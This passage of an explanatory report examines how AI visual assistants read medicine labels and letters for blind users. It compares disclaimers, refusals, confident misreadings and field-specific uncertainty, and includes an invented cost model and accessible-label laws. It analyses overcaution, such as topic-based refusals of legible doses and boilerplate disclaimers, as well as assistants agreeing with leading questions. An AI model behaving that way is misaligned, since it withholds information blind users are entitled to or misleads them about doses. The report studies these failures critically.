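| *Potential and Pitfalls* | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude | Hip X-rays | 96.9%, 76.8% and 60.0% |

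Different definitions explain part of the gap. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in the tests by Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, but Reis found explicit or urgent advice to see a professional in 89% of its answers. Models may have stopped writing "I'm not a doctor" while still writing "see a doctor". The questions also differed, since Reis selected people with undiagnosed symptoms, many of whom had good reason to see a doctor.

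The hip study is harder to reconcile with the results of Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, because the two studies defined disclaimers similarly. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou found disclaimers in at most 11.7% of mammogram answers from three 2024 versions of GPT-4o. The kind of image and the wording of the question may matter as much as the model. Zhang and colleagues' image result comes from 50 answers, all about scans for back pain. None of these studies shows how often an assistant adds a disclaimer when someone asks it to read a pill bottle.

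### What extra words cost a listener

The best evidence on the length of spoken answers comes from *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a University of Maryland study in which 11 blind people used Be My AI in a lab and then in daily life for ten days. The researchers analysed 418 interactions, 55 from the lab and 363 from participants' diaries. The median user input was 20 words in the lab and 10 in the diaries, while the app's responses had medians of 242 and 160 words. These counts appear to cover whole conversations, which typically had about three turns.

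The researchers did not measure time, because people type, dictate and listen at different speeds. The table uses assumed speeds of 180 words a minute for ordinary speech and 300 for an experienced screen reader user. Its last two rows are made-up examples for comparison.

| Text | Words | At 180 words a minute | At 300 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median response, lab | 242 | 81 seconds | 48 seconds |
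| Median response, diary | 160 | 53 seconds | 32 seconds |
| A very long diary conversation | 1,383 | 7 min 41 s | 4 min 37 s |
| Metformin's name, strength and directions | 11 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds |
| A three-sentence medical disclaimer | 26 | 9 seconds | 5 seconds |

At the slower speed, someone who checks five bottles every morning would spend about four and a half hours a year listening to that disclaimer. Putting it at the start delays the dose. Moving it to the end lets the listener stop the speech early, but people who get used to doing this may miss a hedge that comes after the disclaimer.

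Disclaimers probably account for little of the response length that Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues measured, though the study didn't count them. Be My AI did not let users send a question with the first picture, so they got a general description before they could ask anything. Six of the 11 participants considered this a critical limitation. One wanted to ask about a product's protein content before taking the photo. Co-author Hernisa Kacorri described the result as "lengthy responses rather than useful answers" in the university's account of the study (Robinson, 2026).

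Participants rated most conversations as successful despite the long answers, and they were not in a hurry in 84.8% of the diary interactions. The researchers had asked them to submit at least 25 interactions and to try different ways of steering the app, which may have lengthened some conversations. When time was short, participants often wanted shorter answers, and one suggested a "hurry" button.

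"It is very difficult to use this app with bottles," said one woman, who had asked the AI how to improve the picture and tried many angles and distances but still couldn't get a clear one. When participants asked for help with the camera, Be My AI usually gave general tips, such as keeping the room well lit and the camera steady, although the problem was usually focus or cropping. Like a disclaimer, these tips stay the same whatever is wrong with the photo, whereas "the end of the drug's name is outside the picture" would give the user something to correct. More photos resolved 66% of the cases in which the needed information was missing or unreadable, so a specific prompt to try again could often help.

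### Less clutter or less warning?

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou see the decline in disclaimers as a safety problem. They want every medically related answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the question is. MIT Media Lab cites a similar warning by its researcher Pat Pataranutaporn in the *Guardian* that people may trust health content too easily when disclaimers are missing. Blind people can also trust reading apps too much. One Maryland participant relied on an app's readings of packages because she assumed that "the app would not invent information."

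A general reminder might correct that assumption, but the evidence on whether disclaimers change behaviour is mixed. Reis cites work by Henestrosa and Kimmerle suggesting that disclaimers alone may have little effect on what people think or do. Reis also reports that in an experiment with conversational assistants by Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (*Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, 2021), participants who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. Bickmore and his colleagues left open how reactions to warnings change over time, which matters for someone who hears the same warning every morning.

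Even if a disclaimer prompts some people to call, it is a poor sign of which answers are wrong. Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, put ten fictional eye problems to each model five times. Potentially harmful answers were no more common for problems that often drew disclaimers. For corneal erosion, a scratch-like injury to the front of the eye, all ten answers were potentially harmful. DeepSeek R1 included a disclaimer in all five of its answers and ChatGPT-4o in none. For a stye, none of the answers was harmful, but most of ChatGPT-4o's included a disclaimer. The study was small, and its questions were about symptoms, not labels.

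Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou found that disclaimers were more common for high-risk images, such as suspicious mammograms, than for low-risk ones. If models treated labels the same way, they would warn more often about insulin than about vitamin C, however clear the print was. The researchers also found that models that diagnosed images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). That correlation compares models with one another, so it doesn't help someone decide whether to believe a particular answer from their app.

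For requests to read a label, the decline in disclaimers therefore seems to be more a loss of clutter than of useful warnings. The case for a disclaimer is stronger for advice about a dose, because there the disclaimer states a real limit of the answer. A decline in hedges would be much more serious for label reading, but none of these studies measured whether hedges declined. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou suggest that future work examine hedging language and whether models drop disclaimers when they are confident but wrong.

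### Sent to a pharmacist instead

Several of the Maryland participants asked Be My AI for advice on medicines, and it referred them to professionals. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues consider this appropriate because the system isn't qualified to give such advice. They don't report how often this happened or what the app said, so the evidence is anecdotal. They have published 408 of the interactions, which would allow someone else to count the referrals.

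These participants wanted advice, and the study describes no case in which the app refused to read a dosage from a label. The 28 abstentions in the Cornell diary study may include some such refusals, but the published counts do not separate dosages from other text. Assistants may only rarely withhold a printed dose, but there is no good estimate of how often they do.

An ambiguous question could cause such a refusal. "How many of these do I take?" may be a request for the printed directions or for advice, and a model that treats it as a request for advice may send the user to a pharmacist when "one tablet twice a day" is legible in the photo. "What directions are printed on the label?" is less likely to be misread. But the user has to know that the wording matters, and someone who has just heard a refusal may assume that the app never reads doses.

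A pharmacist can look up the prescription and give the dose more reliably than an AI reading a curved label. Asking one is a good way to check a strength when it is in doubt, though it may mean waiting until the pharmacy opens. But over the phone, the pharmacist can't see which of five bottles the caller is holding. Two of the Maryland participants preferred sighted help with medicines.

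## How can a blind person check what the AI read?

A pharmacist can confirm a medication's strength when the AI's reading is in doubt, but few people want to call someone about every bottle and letter. Blind people who use reading apps have worked out quicker checks. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 of them in September and October 2023 for *Misfitting With AI* (2024).

All 26 participants lived in the US and used visual assistance apps or services at least weekly, and 25 were totally blind. The researchers recruited them with the National Federation of the Blind, a membership organisation, so people with less experience of these apps may check less. Every participant used Seeing AI, but only seven used Be My AI, which came out that September, so most of the errors they described come from OCR and older recognition software. The researchers also asked participants not to photograph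 IDs or medical information just for the study, which protected their privacy but probably reduced the number of medicine examples.

### How experienced users check

Most participants advised beginners to try an app first on things that don't matter. One used Be My AI in a bar they knew well, and it listed brands that the bar didn't sell. A user can learn from such trials how readily an app invents things, but not whether a particular reading is correct.

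Experience also lets people work out what a misread word should be. Participants knew that "dot corn" in a web address meant "dot com" and that "Heetos" were Cheetos. This works because misread words sound odd, but a wrong medication strength sounds as normal as the right one.

Other participants used touch and hearing. One app described a supermarket packet as possibly an ice pop or an ice cream bar, but the user could feel three cobs of corn through the wrapping. Another participant could tell tins of beans from tins of tomatoes by shaking them.

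If something was important and the reading seemed wrong, participants asked a sighted person they trusted. For small things, they asked whoever was around. When Be My AI reported a vending machine in the staff room, for example, one teacher asked someone nearby, who confirmed it was there. Another participant asked their father where to point the camera on a utility bill so the photo would show the amount due but not the account number. The bill's layout never changed, so they could reuse his advice every month.

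Many people also compared the results from different apps or devices. One read college letters with both Seeing AI and a portable scanner. But comparing didn't always settle which result was right. When TapTapSee and Seeing AI disagreed about whether an object was a clock or a hat, the user knew only that at least one app was wrong.

The best check in the study didn't require a second reader. A school employee had Be My AI read the extension number on their office phone, then dialled it to see whether the phone would ring. They reached the school counsellor instead. When they told Be My AI about the mistake, it apologised. Another participant asked whether the "hiking pole" in a photo was really a white cane, and Be My AI kept calling it a hiking pole. Questioning the same app again is a weak check because neither an apology nor a repeated answer shows what is in the picture.

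### Would a confidence rating help?

Alharbi and colleagues found that participants disagreed about whether and how apps should report uncertainty. One wanted a percentage, because with a low figure they would know straight away to find a human reader. Another preferred words such as "possible", attached to the uncertain part of the document. A third wanted neither, saying that an app "is working or it's not working" and that they were too busy to hear why.

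One participant doubted that an app could accurately rate its confidence in a reading, because it can't compare the reading with the original document. That is true for any single photo, but a developer can test the app on thousands of labels whose text is known and see how often readings rated 90% are correct. If about 90% of them are, the rating is useful. The test would have to use photos taken by blind people.

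If a label has 40 words and the app reads 95% of them correctly, two are wrong, and one of those could be the strength. Marking the uncertain part, as one participant wanted, is therefore the better idea for labels.

### Checking a bottle and checking a bill

| Check | Pill bottle | Paper bill |
|---|---|---|
| Practise on something familiar | An old bottle shows how the app copes with curved print | An old bill shows whether the app finds the right amount |
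| Touch and sound | Can tell a tube from a bottle, but can't confirm the directions | No help with amounts or dates |
| Ask a sighted person | Can check every field, if they can read small print | Can check every field, but learns about the user's finances |
| Use a second app | Helps most with a new photo and a different kind of software | The same, but both apps may mix up columns |
| Contact the sender | The pharmacist can look up the prescription | The company can look up the balance |

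Using a second app is the quickest of these checks that can cover every field, but the two apps may not be independent. Apps with different names and voices can send the photo to the same model. Suppose an app misreads the strength on 5% of labels. If a second app is equally accurate and its errors are independent, then when both apps give the same strength, it is wrong at most 0.3% of the time. If the second app repeats 60% of the first one's mistakes, that figure rises to about 3%, compared with 5% for one app alone.

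Models from different companies can also make the same mistake. In the Irvine tests, three of the four models misidentified the same pack of Sprite Zero as Pepsi. A user who wants a second opinion should therefore take a new photo, preferably after turning the bottle, and use a plain OCR app if the first reading came from a chat assistant. OCR is less likely than a chat assistant to fill a gap in the text with a familiar dose.

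Bills cause different problems. Seeing AI read the deadline "10/01" on some paperwork as October 1st to one of Alharbi and colleagues' participants, when the date was January 10th. A second app might make the same error, so the user needs to hear the characters as printed and, if they are ambiguous, ask the sender. Seeing AI also mixed lines of a brownie recipe with the nutrition information beside it, probably because it grouped text at the same height. On a bill with columns, the same fault could make the app read last month's balance after the words "amount due".

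Arithmetic can catch some reading errors. On a bill, the previous balance, minus payments, plus new charges, should equal the amount due. On a medicine label, 60 tablets at one tablet twice a day should last 30 days. If the app reads out "two tablets twice a day", they would last only 15, which would be odd if the doctor had described the prescription as a month's supply. This check can't catch a wrong strength, because the strength isn't part of the calculation.

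### Labels and bills that don't rely on a photo

It is more reliable to get the text in a form that no AI has to recognise. ScripTalk, the talking label with a chip, is the leading system in the US. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Assessment of Audible Prescription Drug Labels* (2025) describes how it works.

The patient asks the pharmacy for a talking label. En-Vision America, which makes ScripTalk, lends them a free reader or explains how to use its free phone app, which most patients prefer. When the pharmacist fills the metformin prescription, they write the details to a radio tag (a sticker containing the chip) and attach it to the bottle rather than the cap, because people can mix up caps. At home, the patient scans the tag, and the reader or phone speaks the stored text in any of 25 languages.

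With a talking label, the patient hears whatever information the pharmacy stored. Ideally this is everything on the printed label, but the Minnesota Department of Health advised legislators to specify whether a talking label must repeat all of it or only part.

Talking labels avoid the problems of blur, glare and curved print, but people can still make mistakes. A pharmacist could put the tag on the wrong bottle or the wrong tablets in the right one. If the tag and the printed label both come from the same pharmacy record, an error in that record will appear on both, and comparing them won't reveal it. The patient might later pour the tablets into an old bottle, or the doctor might change the dose by phone. The Minnesota report gives no error rate for talking labels and lists the risk of errors as a question for legislators.

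CVS, a large pharmacy chain, worked with En-Vision America on its own version, Spoken Rx. Walgreens, another chain, has the Talking Pill Reminder, a small device that attaches to the container and plays a recording. The person making the recording could misread the label.

A pharmacy can also put the label text in a QR code. The patient still has to find the code with a phone camera. QR codes contain error-correction data, so a badly damaged one normally fails to open instead of producing a plausible wrong dose. Large print and braille need no device, provided the patient can read them. A talking label may be useless to a deafblind person, but a braille display can show the electronic text.

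The nearest equivalent for a bill is an electronic statement. On an accessible web page, a screen reader reads the amount due from the page's text, so no model has to recognise it from an image. This fails if the company posts a scan of the paper bill, or if its tables don't link each amount to its heading. Opening the statement through the company's own app or a saved address is safer than following a link in an email, which could be a scam.

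### What US pharmacies have to provide

The U.S. Access Board's *Prescription Drug Container Labels* sets out best practices that an 18-member group of disability and industry organisations submitted to the federal agency in July 2013. It says pharmacies should offer audible, braille and large-print labels at no extra charge, and patients who need them should wait no longer than anyone else. An accessible label should contain all the required information on the printed label, in the same order, and any warnings the pharmacist has added. It should go through the same quality control.

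The group said large print should be 18-point bold on non-glossy material, and braille should be on transparent material so that it doesn't hide the print underneath. A sighted helper or a camera can then still read the label.

Congress made these practices voluntary, though the Americans with Disabilities Act and other laws that require effective communication still apply. In 2016, GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed the campaign to publicise the practices and found that the agency in charge had no plans to evaluate the campaign.

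The specific duties come from the states. The Minnesota Department of Health counted 11 states that had passed laws on accessible labels between 2016 and April 2025. They differ a good deal in what they require:

- Nevada's pharmacies have had to offer a free talking reader, or explain how to get one, since January 2018, according to the National Council on Disability's *New Law in Nevada Requires Pharmacies to Provide Prescription Drug Reading Devices* (2018).
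- Colorado's law took effect in August 2024. It gives a pharmacy 28 days to supply a format that no patient has requested there before, as Plural Policy's *HB 24-1115* (2024) explains, and offers hardship grants for equipment.
- Virginia's rule took effect in May 2025. Under the Virginia Administrative Code's *Accessible prescription labels*, it covers patients who tell the pharmacy that they are blind, visually impaired or otherwise unable to read print.
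- Minnesota gave all pharmacies until 1 January 2026 to offer free accessible labels, including large print or braille, according to the Minnesota Department of Health's *Accessible Prescription Drug Labels*. Legislators left out a duty to provide talking labels because they doubted that it was feasible.

Other states have passed laws but not finished putting them into practice. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 4076.8* requires accessible labels to follow the Access Board's advice on formats, making that part of the voluntary advice binding. But the California State Board of Pharmacy (2026) resubmitted its detailed rule for review only in April. Washington adopted rules in January 2025 that take effect in January 2027, but regulators began considering changes after feedback from pharmacies and others, according to the Washington State Register's *WSR 25-23-064*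 (2025).

Iowa's governor approved the Iowa General Assembly's *Accessible Prescription Labels and Related Materials* in May 2026. The law requires the state pharmacy board to have rules in place by 1 January 2027. A pharmacy will then have to provide an accessible label on request or refer the patient to a pharmacy that does.

A federal court case could affect manufacturers' packaging. Eslinger (2026) reported in *DC Circ. Revives Part Of Fight Over Braille-Free Drug Label* that an appeals court in August partly overturned a judgment in favour of the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency had approved a label without braille for a generic version of a drug that doctors often prescribe to blind people. Even if manufacturers had to add braille, the braille wouldn't show how many tablets a patient's doctor had prescribed.

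### Who still depends on a camera

Many people still can't get talking labels nearby. Of the 863 outpatient pharmacies that answered the Minnesota survey in November 2024, 341 (40%) provided them, but 127 of those were outside the state and mostly mail-order. The 214 in Minnesota all belonged to large chains or health systems. The 40% is rough because the survey covered only about half of the state's licensed outpatient pharmacies and had incomplete data from Walgreens and Costco.

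Cost explains much of this. Pharmacies with talking labels reported average start-up costs of about $4,000, then $2,500 a year and $3 a label. An En-Vision America employee estimated that a pharmacy could expect five patients with about five refills each per year, or about 25 labels. At that volume, running costs average $103 a label, or about $14 using the company's own lower figures of $300 a year and $2.20 a label.

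Even a pharmacy with the equipment to make talking labels may not use it well. A CVS representative told the Minnesota Department of Health that every CVS store in the state could make them, but that staff training varied and a pharmacist might not know where the supplies were. Someone who lost their sight recently may also not know that talking labels exist or that they can ask for one, and may not read braille.

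Some prescription-label laws exempt certain pharmacies. Iowa's excludes those in hospitals, nursing homes and jails. These laws also do little for someone with a box of cold medicine from the supermarket or a bottle they filled last year. For these, the camera may be the only way to read the label without help. The Minnesota report mentions apps such as Be My Eyes as an alternative that can read even round containers, but it gives no figures on how often they get the dose right.

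### A routine for a new prescription

Suppose a blind person collects metformin for the first time from a pharmacy with no accessible labels. They can ask the pharmacist what the label says and compare the answer with what the AI reads through the camera.

1. At the counter, the user asks the pharmacist to read out the drug, strength, directions and quantity from the bottle, and records the answer on their phone. The pharmacist reads "metformin, 500 milligrams, one tablet twice a day with food, 60 tablets". The user puts a rubber band round the bottle so that they can find it later.
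2. At home, before the first dose, they photograph the label and ask an app to read the same four fields word for word. They ask "What is the strength?" and not "Is it 500 mg?", because an assistant may simply agree. If the app can't find a field, they turn the bottle and take another photo.
3. They play the recording and compare each field. If all four match, they can be fairly confident that they have the right bottle and directions. They keep the recording and the tablets' original container.
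4. If the app reads 850 mg, they don't use a second app to break the tie. They call the pharmacy on a number they already have, give their name and the prescription number, and ask about the strength before taking a tablet. If the medicine can't wait until the pharmacy opens, they call an out-of-hours pharmacist or doctor.

A pharmacist can't see the bottle over the phone, but was holding it when the user made the recording. Both sources still depend on what the pharmacy printed. If the pharmacy entered the doctor's order wrongly, the two readings would match and still be wrong. To catch that, the user can compare them with what the doctor said, or with the doctor's written instructions if those are online and a screen reader can read them.

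The user should repeat the comparison at each refill, since the doctor may have changed the dose or the pharmacy may have supplied a different strength. At the first visit they can also ask for a talking, braille or large-print label next time, or for the name of a pharmacy that makes them.

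## What should an assistant do with a label or a private letter?

The routine for checking a new prescription works only if the app reads the label aloud and clearly identifies any parts it could not read. Developers could instead build an assistant that does not help with medicines, or one that gives its best guess at everything. Users, researchers and developers disagree about which of the three designs is right.

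### Three positions

Some people would keep AI away from medicines altogether. The AFB respondent whose app gave the instruction to chew a medicine from a tube is one of them, at least for now. When Karamolegkou and colleagues surveyed 106 people with visual impairments, 87% said they used AI for visual help or would consider it, but 9% declined to use it for that at all, citing accuracy, reliability and the lack of a personal touch.

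The best argument for leaving medicines to people holds even if AI is rarely wrong. A wrong strength sounds as plausible as the right one, and each correct reading makes the listener less likely to check the next. One participant in the Cornell diary study gradually stopped cross-checking AI answers because they kept turning out right. But an app that misreads one dose in 100 has a 61% chance of getting the first 50 right, so a run of correct readings is weak evidence that the app doesn't make rare errors. A pharmacist or a talking label avoids this problem. The rule is also easy to follow, because nobody has to judge the quality of a photo they can't see.

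It works less well for someone who has no talking label and finds the pharmacy closed. It also doesn't help with letters, where the human reader is often a relative the user would rather not tell. A person can decide not to ask an AI about medicines and later change their mind, but an assistant that refuses everyone takes away that choice.

AFB takes nearly the opposite view of refusals. In their report, Hanuschock and Silverman advise developers, "Do not censor content in visual descriptions or captions without the user's consent." OpenAI's rule on user-supplied text supports a similar view. One Cornell participant, whose app would not describe features such as eye colour, wanted "at least best-effort estimates with caveats".

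The argument for reading everything is that blind users could combine the assistant's best guess with what they already know, as sighted people do when they see a smudge and a few strokes of the digits on a label. They may remember that the doctor mentioned 850 mg, or they may own two bottles and only need to tell them apart. Withholding the guess deprives them of that evidence. The risk is that a listener who hears "probably 500 mg" may remember the number and forget the "probably". If the model gives no sign that it is guessing, the listener won't hear a caveat at all.

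The third position is to read by default but leave out whatever is illegible. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns this into rules for training a model. The model should copy clear characters exactly, give partly hidden characters that a human could still recognise but mark them as damaged, and leave a space for characters that nobody could recognise. In the paper's example, the word is "Beautiful", with the "e" partly covered and the "ti" completely covered. The model should give the "e" and mark it, but leave a gap for the "ti", even though any reader of English could fill it in.

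An assistant shouldn't guess at illegible characters, even if this may seem pedantic for a word like "Beautiful", because a missing digit can't be worked out from its neighbours. A user who wants to know a drug's usual strength can ask for it. The assistant also has to say in words that something is missing. If only the 8 in "850 mg" is illegible and the assistant just leaves it out, a screen reader will say "50 mg" as it would any other strength.

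Reading everything with caveats and reading only what is legible produce the same reply when the print is clear, but different replies when a digit is only partly legible. Neither approach justifies withholding a dose or a bank balance that a sighted person could read in the photo.

### The behaviours that the Cornell researchers propose

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues end their diary study by proposing nine behaviours for a good visual assistant. They based these on the diaries, the interviews and earlier research, including work on how sighted helpers work with blind people. They did not build an assistant that follows the proposals, so the study does not show whether these behaviours would help.

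Four of the nine are about conversation in general: keeping a neutral tone, agreeing on how much detail to give, asking what the user wants to achieve, and adapting to the user's abilities and situation. The other five apply directly to labels and letters.

An assistant should read everything relevant as well as it can, with caveats. In the paper's example, the assistant says that a cake appears to be chocolate and advises checking the nutritional label for allergens. That caveat doesn't much help someone who is asking because they can't read the label. For a medicine, the caveat should suggest a check the user can carry out.

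The assistant should also say how sure it is. One participant wanted VisionPal to say something like "I can't be too sure, but based on what I see, this is probably..." Another asked it whether a piece of cheese had blue mould. VisionPal answered that none was visible, but a friend nearby then confirmed that there was some. The researchers give the example of an assistant that is "moderately confident" that some fruit is ripe and suggests smelling and squeezing it. A user can't check a dose that way, so for a label the assistant should instead name the field it is unsure of and say who could confirm it.

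Camera guidance should refer to things a blind person can feel or hear. In the example, the user turns a can slowly clockwise until the app plays a sound. This would work well for a pill bottle, but it requires live video, because an app that takes single photos can't detect when the directions on the label turn to face the camera. AFB also recommends tactile or audible cues for taking the picture.

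For private content, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues want the assistant to alert the user and let them decide what to do. In their example, the assistant notices an address on a letter and suggests moving the camera down to the main text, unless the user wants it to see the address as well. They ask app makers to provide such alerts "without blocking access". If the app sends photos to a server, the company already has the address by the time the assistant gives an alert or refuses to read the letter. But an alert still lets the user choose not to have an account number read aloud on a bus.

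Someone who sorts the mail every morning would soon tire of alerts that letters contain addresses. The Cornell researchers suggest letting users set the level of privacy protection for different locations, so a person who lives alone might turn the alerts off at home and leave them on at work.

Last, the assistant should hand over to a person or another source when it can't help. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of navigation aids for blind people, argues that handover is a design goal and not just a fallback for when the model fails. It draws on interdependence, the idea from disability studies that disabled people live within networks of people who help one another. In that spirit, an assistant that refers a user to their pharmacist would give them the prescription number and the one question to ask, rather than just saying "Consult your pharmacist."

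AFB recommends that developers not censor without consent, but also that they give users realistic expectations, so that people don't rely too heavily on AI for medical information. These recommendations seem to conflict, but a developer can follow both by publishing how often the app misreads doses and letting users decide whether to use it. A person who wants no AI readings of medicines could consent to that censorship by turning them off in the settings. AFB also wants users to be able to switch easily between cloud and on-device processing, or to choose on-device permanently. That would answer the objection to privacy alerts that come too late.

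### What researchers have tested

The closest study to a test of stated uncertainty is *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025). The researchers sent each picture three times to each of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and used software to summarise where the nine descriptions agreed and disagreed, rather than asking a model how sure it was. Fifteen blind and low-vision people had up to four minutes per picture to name any claims they thought unreliable.

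With a single description, participants named, per picture, an average of 0.53 claims they doubted. With the summary and a merged description that listed the variations, they named 2.62, or 4.9 times as many. Most of the extra suspicion was justified. Of the 118 claims they named, 63 were incorrect, 28 could not be confirmed from the picture, 13 were false alarms, and most of the rest were matters of opinion. With single descriptions, they caught only 7 incorrect claims.

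Wording alone was a poor guide to accuracy. One participant called the description of a chart very reliable because it didn't say "perhaps" or "there may be", although the chart was one of the pictures whose descriptions had the most factual errors. Another participant was told that the models disagreed about whether a medicine bottle was square or round. He said he could check by holding it, and would then distrust the model that had got the shape wrong. That is sensible, but a model can get the shape right and still misread the medicine's strength.

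Thirteen of the 15 participants found a plain list of nine descriptions too much to take in, and some felt overwhelmed by the merged version too. Participants disagreed about how an app should express support for a claim. Five preferred to hear which models agreed, four preferred percentages, four wanted no indication, and two preferred phrases such as "moderately supported". Chen and colleagues chose difficult pictures and counted the claims people doubted, so their study doesn't show whether anyone would take the right dose more often.

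He and colleagues tested abstention more directly. They blurred or covered characters in pictures of identity cards, receipts and other documents, and scored how closely each model's output matched what was still legible. On 400 test pictures, GPT-4o averaged 30 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 35. A small open model that the researchers had trained on their rules averaged 58, and it did about as well on standard reading tests as before. The comparison probably favours this model because it was trained on similar damage. Still, the result suggests that developers can train a model to leave gaps without making it worse at ordinary reading.

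### One smudged label, four replies

Suppose a bottle of metformin has this label, with ■ marking a character that the photo does not show clearly:

- Maria Lopez
- Metformin tablets ■■0 mg
- Take one tablet twice a day with food
- Quantity 60, refills 2
- Prescription number 4471902
- Expires March 2027

The tablets are 850 mg. Ms Lopez, who is blind, asks an assistant to read her the label.

| Type of reply | What she hears |
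|---|---|
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, I can't help with prescription medicines. Please contact your pharmacist." |
| Confident misreading | "Maria Lopez. Metformin tablets, 500 mg. Take one tablet twice a day with food. Quantity 60, refills 2. Prescription number 4471902. Expires March 2027." |
| Reading with a general disclaimer | The same misreading, followed by "I'm an AI and can make mistakes. Always check with a doctor or pharmacist before taking any medicine." |
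| Verbatim reading with the doubtful field named | "Maria Lopez. Metformin tablets. I can't read the strength: it has three digits, and only the last one, a zero, is clear. Take one tablet twice a day with food. Quantity 60, refills 2. Prescription number 4471902. Expires March 2027. To get the strength, tilt the bottle slightly away from the light and take another photo." |

After the refusal, Ms Lopez doesn't know which medicine she is holding, although seven of the eight fields were legible. She also doesn't know whether another photo would help.

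The confident misreading might do no harm that evening, because the directions are right and she would take one tablet whatever strength she had heard. It would matter if she also had an old bottle of 500 mg tablets and treated the two bottles as the same, or if she went into hospital and told the staff that she took 1,000 mg a day when she takes 1,700 mg.

The general disclaimer gives her no reason to doubt the strength more than any other field.

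The reply that identifies the doubtful field takes the longest to hear, but she can use most of it immediately and knows what is missing. Someone who favours best-effort reading might add "probably 500 mg", but that guess would be wrong here. It would be safer to say that ordinary metformin tablets with a three-digit strength come in 500 and 850 mg, as long as the assistant makes clear that this is general knowledge, not text from the label.

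If the ink has rubbed off, no photo will show the tablets' strength. An assistant can't always tell rubbed ink from glare in one photo, so it's reasonable to ask for a second, but not to keep asking for more. If the second photo is no better, the assistant should suggest that she call the pharmacy, give prescription number 4471902 and ask for the strength.

The same kind of reply suits a bank letter with a smudged amount. The assistant would read the letter, say that the amount is unclear, and, if she has privacy alerts turned on, ask before reading out the account number.

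### A decision example with invented numbers

How likely must an error be before refusing is better than reading? Let p be the chance that a reading of the dose is wrong. Suppose that a misread dose costs 100, and that getting no reading costs 10, for the trouble and delay of finding someone to ask. A specific warning costs 1, for the listening time and needless checks, and it leads the user to catch 80% of the errors. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. The expected costs are:

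plain reading = 100p

reading with a specific warning = 20p + 1

refusal = 10

The 20 in the middle line is the harm from a misread dose multiplied by 20%, the share of errors that the warning doesn't catch.

| Chance of error (p) | Plain reading | Reading with a specific warning | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 20% | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| 45% | 45 | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 60 | 13 | 10 |

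Reading the text without a warning is best when p is below 1.25%. Between 1.25% and 45%, it is better to add the warning. Refusing is better than reading with a warning only when p is above 45%.

The case for refusing is much stronger if the assistant can't give a specific warning. The choice is then between 100p for answering and 10 for refusing, so refusal is better once p exceeds 10%. In the Cornell diary study, nearly half of GPT-4o's answers to reading requests contained something false. Someone might reasonably not want such a model used for medicines, although that figure isn't an estimate of p for a dose.

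More generally, let M be the cost of a misread dose, R the cost of no reading, w the cost of the warning and c the share of errors it catches. Refusal beats a warned reading when

p > (R − w) / ((1 − c) × M).

| Change to the example | Refusal beats a warned reading when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| The warning catches 50% of errors | 18% |
| The warning catches no errors, like a disclaimer that nobody acts on | 9% |
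| A misread dose costs 1,000, as it might with insulin | 4.5% |
| No reading costs 3, because a pharmacist is at hand | 10% |
| No reading costs 30, because nobody is available and the medicine can't wait | Never |

The example also assigns no penalty to an error that the user catches, although the user still has to find out the right dose. If each caught error carries a penalty of 10, the same as a refusal, the 45% threshold falls to about 32%. The example also assumes that everyone who gets a refusal waits and asks. If one in ten guesses instead, and half of those guesses are wrong, the penalty for a refusal rises to 15 and the threshold rises to 70%.

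The share of errors that a warning catches is the hardest number to guess. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* shows that automatic checks can work very well or introduce errors of their own. One safety check cut unsafe outputs from 45 to 1 without removing any correct medicine. But the step that matched doses to nearby numbers caused 7 of the 8 dosing errors on medicines that the system had named correctly.

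An assistant can also leave out a single field. Suppose that reading the rest of the label and asking for another photo of the strength has a loss of 4, because the user gets most of what they wanted. This is better than guessing the strength with a warning when 20p + 1 > 4, or p > 15%. On these numbers, people who want best guesses and people who want abstention are both partly right, because guessing is better when the digits are a little blurred and abstaining is better when they are nearly gone.

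A rule based on topic gives the same answer whatever p is. Suppose 100 people photograph medicine labels. In 90 photos the dose is sharp and p is 1%, and in the other ten it is badly blurred and p is 60%. A topic rule that refuses all 100 produces a total loss of 1,000. Reading them all without a warning produces a loss of 690, or 238 if every reading includes a specific warning. Reading the sharp ones plainly and declining the blurred ones produces a loss of 190. The topic rule does worst because it turns away 90 people whose labels were easy to read. It also fails to protect someone who photographs a blurred list of allergens on a jar of sauce, because sauce isn't a medical topic.

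The topic affects M, the harm from a misreading, so an assistant should require a sharper photo before it reads out an insulin dose. But when the label is sharp, reading it with a warning is still better than refusing. Even if M is 1,000 for a misread dose, the expected harm of reading it with a warning is 3 when p, the chance of a misreading, is 1%, compared with 10 for refusing.

A rule based on legibility can also be too strict. After a redesign, the on-device prescription reader found 67% of the medicines in the same photos, up from 8%, and still produced no unsafe output. According to the paper, the main remaining limit is the minimum OCR confidence score.

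### What an evaluation would have to count

To compare assistants on this task, testers would first ask sighted people to decide which fields in each photo are legible. They could then sort every reply field by field.

| | The assistant gives a value | The assistant says it can't read the field | The assistant refuses because of the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The field is legible | Correct, or a wrong field | Needless abstention | Needless refusal |
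| The field is illegible | Missed abstention, even if the guess happens to be right | Correct | The user doesn't learn that a new photo could help |

Character error rate, the usual measure of reading accuracy, is the share of characters that a system gets wrong. It can hide serious errors because it counts every character equally. A label with 200 characters and one wrong digit has an error rate of only 0.5%, even if that digit is in the dose. The similarity formula that He and colleagues use would give "500 mg" two-thirds of the full score when the label says "850 mg", but a strength should count as either right or wrong.

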